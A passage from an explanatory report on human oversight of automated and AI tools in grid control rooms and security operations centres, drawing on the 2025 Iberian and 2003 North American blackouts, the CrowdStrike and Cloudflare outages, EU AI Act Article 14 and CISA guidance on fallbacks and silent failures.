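The three groups of generators had been producing 2,010 MW. That is about 8 per cent of the demand Spain lost, which was 25,638 MW according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The voltage was too high. Some generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and caused more generators to disconnect. Operators can lower voltage by connecting shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to disconnect reactors earlier, when oscillations on the grid caused periods of low voltage. They switched the reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest.

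Twenty-four seconds is far too short for an operator to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. A factory worker can hit a stop button faster than that, but the worker already knows which button to press. On the Iberian grid, an operator would have had to work out why generators in several provinces were disconnecting and which reactors would help.

Automatic action did not stop the collapse either. Both countries' defence plans disconnected customers, which is the usual remedy when generation falls short of demand, but high voltage had caused this collapse. Disconnecting customers can even make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines raise voltage.

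People had more time earlier in the day, as the first significant voltage variations began at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. Some of the causes were much older. Many renewable generators ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. Engineers and regulators could have changed these arrangements beforehand. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) notes that the technology for the panel's recommended solutions already exists.

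### A fast intrusion

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time between getting into one machine and moving to another. CrowdStrike, which sells detection software, reported in its *2026 Global Threat Report* that the criminal intruders it observed took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds.

Suppose an alert waits 12 minutes in the queue, triage takes 15 minutes, a call to the account's owner takes five and locking the account takes one. The total, 33 minutes, is longer than the average breakout time. Without the queue, it would be 21 minutes, so reducing false alerts could do more for oversight than making triage slightly faster. Even 21 minutes would be too slow for intruders who moved on sooner, and no team could review an alert before the fastest intruders moved on.

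The 29 minutes may also have started some time before the first alert. If a detector reacts only when the intruder starts copying files, they may already be over.

Analysts' capacity also varies. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, argue that AI tools in cyber defence produce reasoning faster than anyone can read it, so human attention limits oversight. They cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them. Most systems that select cases for human review do so only by each case's risk or uncertainty, as if the reviewer were always equally able to judge it.

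Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the reviewer's workload from the surroundings. Their example is a submarine, where navigating in crowded waters leaves the crew little attention for alerts. Software would hold back low-value alerts when the workload is high, and pass on more of them when outside connections make an attack more likely. It would save every case it handled alone for later audit, and sometimes send people routine cases to keep them in practice. The proposal is untested, and they present the link between surroundings and review performance as a hypothesis. A power company could test something similar during storms, when its control room is busiest and a wrongly locked account does the most harm.

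### Planning early and choosing late

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT to think aloud as they worked, and found that time pressure rises as forecast uncertainty falls. A day ahead, operators have time to compare remedies but do not know exactly which lines will overload. When an overload occurs, they know where it is but have little time to respond.

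| Time frame | Forecast uncertainty | Time pressure | What operators and software should produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | High | Low | Groups of plans for different weather forecasts |
| Same day | Medium | Medium | Plans that operators can adopt in stages |
| Real time | Low | High | One plan that makes the grid safe again |

Operators can therefore do much of the work of understanding and deciding before the event. In one of their scenarios for the day ahead, two weather forecasts lead to different overloads. The operator asks the software to test each remedy against the other forecast to find a plan that works in both. On the day itself, the operator adopts a set of plans, and the software recalculates as forecasts change and alerts the operator if the plans are no longer good enough.

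In the real-time scenario, an unexpected outage has already occurred. The operator starts with the plans calculated in advance for that outage, then checks with current data whether the grid would survive a further loss. To save time, the operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes. Even that could be too long for line B, because taking five minutes instead of three to choose a remedy would use up the operator's two spare minutes.

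The finding comes from two sessions in one company's control room, and Koster and colleagues did not measure time pressure or test whether their proposed ways of working lead to better decisions. It is plausible for overloads that develop from weather and demand, but it fits cyber defence less well because an analyst has no forecast of which account an intruder will use. A SOC can still prepare by deciding in advance how to respond to any stolen account.

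### What automation leaves to people

Preparation also has to include the operator's skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the others, including the unusual cases. People also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But they now rarely practise the work, so their skills decline. When they do take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than before.

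Monitoring an automated system is a poor substitute for operating it. Bainbridge noted that people cannot keep their attention for long on a system in which little happens. If designers installed a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, it makes little sense to expect a person to check its decisions in real time.

Automation can greatly reduce how much practice operators get. Suppose a control room has 60 line overloads a year, shared equally among six teams, so that each team handles ten. If software then resolves 54 of them without help, each team handles only one a year, which the software could not resolve.

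Gaube and colleagues see the same problem with newer AI systems. They cite, among other evidence, an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which raised the concern that doctors lose skill after exposure to AI. An observational study cannot rule out other explanations, and colonoscopy is very different from control-room work. CISA and its partner agencies nevertheless warn that staff who depend heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

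Bainbridge's argument concerns automatic control and applies less strongly to decision support. An operator who chooses among three plans from GridOptions still practises judging remedies but gets less practice at finding them. The argument would also weaken if software became better than people at rare, difficult cases. The tests of detectors on unfamiliar attacks are evidence against this, since most of the detectors did much worse on those attacks than on familiar ones.

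Training can replace some of the lost practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most successful automatic systems, who seldom have to step in, may need the most training. With two simulator exercises a month, each team in the example would practise on 24 difficult overloads a year. Sterz and colleagues recommend including the tool's errors in such training so that people learn to recognise them.

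### Authorising narrow responses in advance

When people cannot act in time, they can decide beforehand what software may do without asking. For example, a security operations centre might let software lock an office account for 30 minutes if the account logs in from a new country and then starts copying files. A person still makes the decision, but for a whole class of cases in advance.

The case for this is strongest when waiting for approval would often mean acting too late. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, M the harm from an attack that nobody stops in time, and F the cost of a false lock. Suppose a reviewer never locks an innocent account but is too late for a share s of real attacks. Automatic locking then prevents an average of psM in harm per alert, at a cost of (1 − p)F. It is worthwhile when

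p / (1 − p) > F / (sM)

Suppose an unstopped attack costs $100,000 and the reviewer is too late half the time. If a false lock costs $500, automatic locking is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack is above about 1 per cent. If a false lock costs $5,000, for example because it delays repairs in a storm, the probability has to be above about 9 per cent. This supports automatic locks on office accounts and human approval for accounts that control substations. If reviewers were always in time, there would be no reason to bypass them.

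Advance authorisation also lets people make decisions while they are rested and have time to consult others. Engineers can test a rule approved in advance in simulation, which they cannot do with a decision made during an emergency. Grid operators have long used such rules in protective relays.

Some researchers use the model's uncertainty, rather than a fixed rule, to decide when it may act alone. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a model gives a set of possible answers that includes the correct one with at least a specified probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set, which has made decisions more accurate in certain tasks. The guarantee can be misleading when attacks are rare, because a model that always answers "harmless" is then nearly always right.

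There are also serious arguments against authorising responses in advance. The people who write a rule can foresee only some situations. Spain and Portugal's automatic disconnection of customers, for example, worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a different kind of emergency.

Responses that make sense separately can also do harm together. A generator that disconnects at high voltage protects itself, but in April 2025 each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. The expert panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Similarly, a rule that isolates any computer showing signs of an intruder could shut down a control centre if a faulty software update made every computer look infected.

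An attacker can turn an automatic response against its owner. If a few suspicious logins are enough to lock an account, an attacker could lock out a repair team during a storm without breaking into anything. Faster action also does not guarantee a better result. In the simulation described earlier, letting a language model act on high-confidence cases made the response much faster, but the SOC succeeded in containing far fewer attacks.

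The cost calculation above also leaves out scale. The detector in the first false-alarm example is precise enough to justify automatic locks if each false lock costs $500, but it would lock about 1,000 innocent accounts a day. No help desk could reopen that many with a quick phone call for each, so each false lock would cost far more than $500.

Keeping the authority narrow can reduce most of these objections but not eliminate any of them. The SOC's rule could exclude accounts with access to operational technology and stop after five locks in an hour, when a person would have to take over. This would limit the damage from a faulty update or an attacker who triggers locks deliberately, but an intruder who uses more than five accounts in an hour would get past the rule. The locks should expire unless someone renews them, and so should the rule, because a suitable permission may become dangerous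 as the network changes.

### What official guidance and law require

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has warned about human involvement in name only. An operator is involved in name only if their job is to approve recommendations that they have neither the time nor the information to judge. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control.

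Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners, dated December 2025, advises companies to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a person in the loop. The agencies urge caution where AI does influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend requiring a person to intervene under certain conditions, for example when a safety threshold is reached or a sensor conflicts. They write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. They also want buyers to be able to switch off AI features in the equipment they purchase. AI actions should be logged under a separate identity, they advise, which would help investigators tell them from an operator's.

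Having a person in the loop does not always protect the system. In Spain, the manual switching of reactors was too slow. The guidance partly allows for this by accepting that some sectors need faster responses than others. Its preference for human involvement makes most sense for learned systems whose errors are hard to predict, and less sense for a protective relay that follows a simple, tested rule.

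Article 14 of the European Union's binding AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or in supplying electricity.

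| | Guidance from CISA and its partners | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Points where people intervene, and control over AI features | Overseers can disregard or override an output, or stop the system |
| Knowledge | Training in how to interpret AI output and check it against other sensors | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
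| Self-control and intentions | Clear roles, and fewer false alarms that distract operators | Overseers remain aware of automation bias |
| Time | A warning that problems may escalate before operators notice | No explicit test, but measures must suit the risks and context |

Article 14 deals most fully with the overseer's knowledge and power to intervene. The right to stop a system is less useful for decision support than for a machine, because switching off the tool that advises on line B does not reduce the load on the line. A provider could also supply all the listed functions and still leave the operator too little time to use them. The requirement that oversight measures suit the context arguably rules this out, but regulators and courts have not yet settled how much time is enough.

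Much of the software used in grids and cyber defence may fall outside these duties. Recital 55, which explains how to read the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the safety of people and property. A tool that recommends switching actions to prevent overloads might qualify, while a routine demand forecast probably would not. Under the recital, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A SOC tool that can cut off a substation's network connection might therefore fall outside the high-risk duties, even though a mistake could leave operators unable to control the substation's breakers. If the same product also advised the control room, it would no longer be intended solely for cybersecurity.

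The duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the duties apply, a European power company that wants effective oversight has to write the requirements into its own contracts and procedures. These could include a time limit for each step, measured in simulator exercises with the people who will be on shift.

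## When the support system itself fails

Operators need enough time and authority to correct a tool, and they also need to know whether it is working. Decision support can fail in four ways, which look very different to the operator.

| Failure | Example | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | A tool recommends moving 100 MW when line B needs 225 MW | A recommendation, which a power-flow calculation can test |
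| Silence | The alarm program stalls | A quiet screen, as on a calm day |
| Stale information | A display still shows line B at 500 MW after it has reached 740 MW | A plausible number |
| Wrong action at many sites | A faulty update crashes the same program at every utility that uses it | Trouble everywhere at once, which may look like an attack |

### Why silence is hard to notice

A program that crashes usually leaves an error message or a blank screen. When an alarm program merely stops producing alarms, the operator sees nothing unusual, because most of the time there is nothing to report. If a working tool produces warnings at random, at an average rate λ, the chance of hearing nothing for a time t is

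P(silence) = e^(−λt)

Cutting false alerts makes a failed detector harder to notice, because longer silences become normal. If alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance that a working detector stays silent falls below 5 per cent after about three times the average gap between alerts. Half an hour of silence is therefore suspicious if alerts normally arrive every ten minutes. A security detector that raises 1,000 alerts a day would reach that threshold after about four minutes, but one that raises a single alert a week could be out of action for three weeks before anyone had equally good grounds to investigate.

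Stale information can be even more misleading, because the operator sees a number that seems to confirm that all is well. Real power flows fluctuate, so a perfectly flat line is a clue that the data is stale, but only someone who looks at the trend can notice it.

### The 2003 blackout in North America

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* is the official account. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, was responsible for monitoring a wider area for dangers. Both had computer trouble that afternoon.

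| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a poor result because its grid model includes a line that is out of service |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected the model, but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
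| 15:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines hits a tree and trips |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen |
| 15:32, 15:41 | The second and third lines hit trees and trip |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is fully back in service |
| 16:06 | The loss of a fourth major line starts the uncontrollable cascade |

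FirstEnergy's alarm program had apparently stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. When the server failed, its software, including the stalled program, moved to the backup as designed. The restart at 15:08 looked successful because diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running. The diagnostics did not show whether alarms were reaching the operators, and the IT staff did not ask the operators.

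The system did not alert operators when its alarms failed. Both servers had automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. While the servers were down, charts of line loadings kept scrolling, but the pens drew only the last valid value. Operators' screens normally refreshed within three seconds but sometimes took as long as 59.

Most of the measurements were still good, and the system went on sending them to MISO and to AEP, a neighbouring utility. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the displays by hand, though slowly. But when AEP phoned at 14:32 to report that a line had briefly tripped, FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report, which was correct, because there had been no alarm.

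MISO could not fill the gap because it had no valid state estimate and so could not run contingency analysis. At about 14:40, its staff discovered that the state estimator was not running automatically. The estimator then failed to find a solution because another line had tripped and the grid model still showed it in service. A MISO operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was working, and MISO learned that it was out only after a phone call to another coordinator.

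The first line to fail was carrying only 44 per cent of its rating when it hit the tree, so better overload warnings would not have predicted the failure. A working alarm would have revealed the loss and given the operators an hour to respond. They would also have needed contingency analysis, which FirstEnergy did not routinely run, to see that the grid could no longer withstand another failure.

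The blackout shows how people behave when they depend on a tool and do not know it has stopped working. It is not evidence of how often trained models make mistakes, because none of the software that failed used machine learning. The alarm system dated from 1995, and state estimation works by solving the grid's equations. Besides the software failures, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed inadequate tree trimming and an inadequate understanding of the grid.

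### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's detection program runs partly in the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company frequently sends it small files of new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed customers' Windows computers:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule defined with 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20.
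2. Every rule used in testing accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never had to read it. The first rules sent to customers were the same.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that did depend on the 21st value. The program that checks new rules approved it, on the assumption that all 21 values would be there.
4. On customers' computers, the detection program tried to read the missing value, reached beyond the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

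CrowdStrike had not sent Channel File 291 to a small group of computers first. Its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) acknowledges a "widespread outage" and reports that customers restored many machines within hours. About 99 per cent of installations of the affected program were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

The program includes trained models, but CrowdStrike's engineers had written the faulty rules by hand, and the company describes such rules as separate from its AI. The outage is therefore not evidence about the accuracy of learned detectors. It does show that several successful releases are weak evidence of reliability when none of them used the faulty part of the program. A trained model sent to every customer at once, through a program with the same kernel access, could cause the same damage.

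### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for websites. It uses a trained model to score each request so that customers can block automated visitors, or bots. A file lists the model's features, which are the traits of a request that it bases the score on. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it across its network because attackers change tactics quickly.

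On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the model's feature file began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the faulty file exceeded the 200-feature limit of the software that read it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file doubled in size, which would bring 60 features to only about 120, so the published figures do not fully explain the growth.

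The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and visitors to sites that used it got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, with no error to show that the scores were meaningless.

The cause was hard to find. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each run could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down too. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first customer errors. Most traffic did not recover until 14:30, after engineers replaced the file with an earlier version, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

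The outage began with a fault in conventional software, not a bad prediction by the learned bot-detection model. The software built the model's input file incorrectly, and other conventional software could not handle the file. The case shows that a learned model can add a stream of frequently changing data to a system, and that an ordinary fault in that stream can stop services unrelated to the model's task. It does not show that learned models are more fragile than hand-written rules, since CrowdStrike's rules failed in much the same way.

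### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several components fail together. FirstEnergy's backup server ran the same stalled program, so it offered no protection against a fault in that program.

Suppose ten utilities each use a tool that fails 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The tools might fail independently, or all ten utilities might rely on the same one.

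| | Ten independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of utilities without a working tool | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At least one utility affected | 9.6% of the time | 1% of the time |
| Two or more affected | 0.4% of the time | 1% of the time |
| All ten affected | 0.01¹⁰, effectively never | 1% of the time |

When utilities share a tool, failures become rarer but much more widespread. That is a bad trade-off if ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of one, as they probably would on a connected grid. In 2003, AEP could warn FirstEnergy because AEP's own alarms were working. If both had relied on one alarm service and it had failed, neither could have warned the other.

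One argument for sharing a tool is that one large supplier may be able to afford better testing than ten small ones. If the shared tool failed only 0.2 per cent of the time, the average number of utilities affected at any moment would fall from 0.1 to 0.02, but all ten would still lose the tool at the same time for about 18 hours a year.

Tools from different vendors are seldom fully independent. If each tool fails a share q of the time, and a share β of those failures come from a cause common to all ten, then

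P(all fail) ≈ βq

With q at 1 per cent and β at only 5 per cent, all ten fail together for about four hours a year. The common cause might be a cloud provider, a weather service or a language model that several vendors use. Machine-learning tools that share no software can also make the same mistakes, because models trained on the same data tend to be wrong on the same cases. A utility that wants independent tools therefore has to check what each one depends on, as well as who sells it.

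### Health signals that test the whole path

FirstEnergy's diagnostics tested whether processes were running. A stronger test sends an artificial event through the whole system, from the incoming measurement to the operator's screen. If this test ran every minute and 1 per cent of the test alarms failed to arrive by chance, a warning after every miss would produce about 14 false warnings a day. Waiting for three misses in a row would cut that to about one every two years, if the misses were independent, and operators would still learn of a dead system within about three minutes.

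The program that counts missing test alarms should run on separate equipment, or the fault that stops the alarms may stop it too. Its warning should go to the operators as well as the IT staff. Stale data need a different check, because a working system can still pass on old values. The display should show when each value was measured and mark any value that is too old to use.

A learned tool also needs test cases with known answers. On Cloudflare's older software, a few stored requests from known human visitors would have shown that every score was zero. Such tests can show that a model is running and reading its inputs correctly, but not that it is still accurate on new kinds of cases.

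### Staged release and rollback

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have both adopted staged release, in which an update goes first to a small group of machines and spreads only if they keep working normally. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, which affected about 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. This outage also followed a nearly instant worldwide change of settings (InfoQ, 2026). Cloudflare now releases most such changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong.

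Staged release works best against faults that appear quickly on most machines. The CrowdStrike file would probably have crashed computers in the first group within minutes. A fault that affects one computer in 1,000 would escape a first group of 1,000 more than a third of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A fault that appears only in an emergency could pass every stage if no emergency occurs during the release. A single control room has no fleet to divide into groups, but it can give the new version a silent trial first.

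If an update is released gradually and takes a day to reach everyone, the last customers spend that day without protection against the attack it is meant to stop. Security companies therefore need a faster path for urgent updates, but even that path should include a brief trial on a few machines.

An outage on 20 February 2026 shows both the value of gradual change and its limits. Cloudflare was automating a risky manual task, the removal of customers' internet addresses from its network, as part of the programme to prevent further outages. Because of a programming error, the new software treated every block of customer-owned addresses as due for removal. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the software worked through the list step by step, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Testing had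 not exposed the error because the artificial test data were inadequate.

Rollback, returning to an earlier version, can be quick when engineers know what to reverse. In November, Cloudflare deployed a good file six minutes after it stopped producing bad ones, but it had taken almost three hours to reach that point. In February, stopping the faulty software did not undo the changes it had made. Some customers could restore their addresses themselves, but others had also lost settings that Cloudflare had to rebuild, and full recovery took more than four more hours. Similarly, if a utility's trained model has already changed the records used to train its replacement, rolling back the model does not undo those changes.

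Cloudflare's software now keeps the last good settings when it cannot read new ones, a policy the company calls "fail stale". This is sensible for a list of bot-detection features, which is nearly as useful an hour later, but relying on an old reading of the flow on line B would be dangerous because the flow can go from safe to overloaded in seconds. If no old settings are available, Cloudflare chooses for each service whether to let traffic through unchecked or block it. A SOC faces the same choice when a login detector fails. Allowing all logins may admit an intruder, but blocking them may lock out the engineers needed to repair the grid.

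### When to stop using the tool

People need to agree in advance when to abandon a failing tool, because switching gets harder during an emergency. At 15:42 on the day of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's staff considered a complete restart, which was later found to be the only fix for the alarm problem. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer functions during the restart.

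A reasonable threshold for abandoning a forecasting model is the error of the simpler method that would replace it. If a control room runs both continuously and the trained model does worse over a whole day, operators should switch to the simpler method. Comparing them over a day rather than an hour keeps chance errors from causing constant switching. The simpler method may also get worse during a sudden change such as the 2020 lockdowns, so a live comparison would be more reliable than a fixed limit based on that method's past performance.

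This does not work for a tool that looks for rare attacks, because the SOC may not learn for months that the tool missed one. The threshold for such a tool has to depend on things that staff can observe, such as three missing test alarms, a wrong answer on a known case or an unavailable log. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and planning how to bypass a failed tool. The plan also needs a condition for returning to the tool, such as operators confirming that they are receiving alarms again. FirstEnergy's restart would not have met that condition.

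A second, different tool can make the switch easier, but only if it provides the information people need. A few of FirstEnergy's charts were connected directly to instruments and worked all afternoon, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which gave little idea of what was happening to individual lines. For advice on remedies, a conventional power-flow program is a better backup for a surrogate than a second surrogate trained on the same simulations.

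### Practising without the tool

Manual operation takes people as well as procedures. The outage requests that language-model agents now help to review in California take about 40 hours of staff time a day, or five people working eight-hour shifts. If an organisation reassigns those people, it no longer has a full manual fallback. Similarly, if a triage tool that closes 61 per cent of alerts stops working, analysts have about 2.6 times as many alerts to handle. The SOC then needs an agreed order of priorities, perhaps starting with accounts that can reach operational technology.

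Practice also exposes hidden dependencies. Cloudflare's engineers used the company's own security products to reach the systems they had to repair, so an outage could shut them out. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it gave them few tools. Cloudflare has since set up alternative access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. The company has not published how long they took or what went wrong, so the drill does not prove that it is ready for another outage.

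Announced drills also don't test whether the team would notice a silent failure, which is the hardest part of dealing with one. In a simulator, an instructor could freeze the alarms without warning and measure how long the team takes to notice.

Customers need their own fallbacks for when a supplier fails. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to reverse those changes. These workarounds may keep people working, but they can leave openings for an attacker long after the outage ends.

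### Whether utilities maintain a fallback

Very little public evidence shows how many utilities test their AI tools for silent failure or practise working without them. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) required FirstEnergy to write a procedure for telling operators when they had lost a critical function. It also required MISO to ensure that state estimation and contingency analysis could run at least every ten minutes, and to provide backups for functions critical to reliability. These requirements directly addressed the failures in the blackout, but they applied to conventional software at two organisations more than twenty years ago.

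On 17 September 2026, New York State's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into the use of AI by electric, gas and water utilities. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls it an audit, but it starts with the utilities' own accounts. They had 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission will judge these against commonly accepted frameworks for managing AI. Its concerns include configuration errors and "functional brittleness", both relevant to the failures described here. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses conventional machine learning or generative AI.

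An inventory could reveal common-mode risks that no single utility can see, such as several utilities depending on the same model or cloud service, but only if utilities name their suppliers and those suppliers' own dependencies. The news reports mention neither such a requirement nor any duty to test a fallback. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulation. Policies alone would not show that a utility is ready for a failure, since FirstEnergy had a backup server in 2003 and it failed within 13 minutes. To assess readiness, the commission would need the date of each utility's last exercise without the tool, the time staff took to notice the failure, and the share of the work they could still do.
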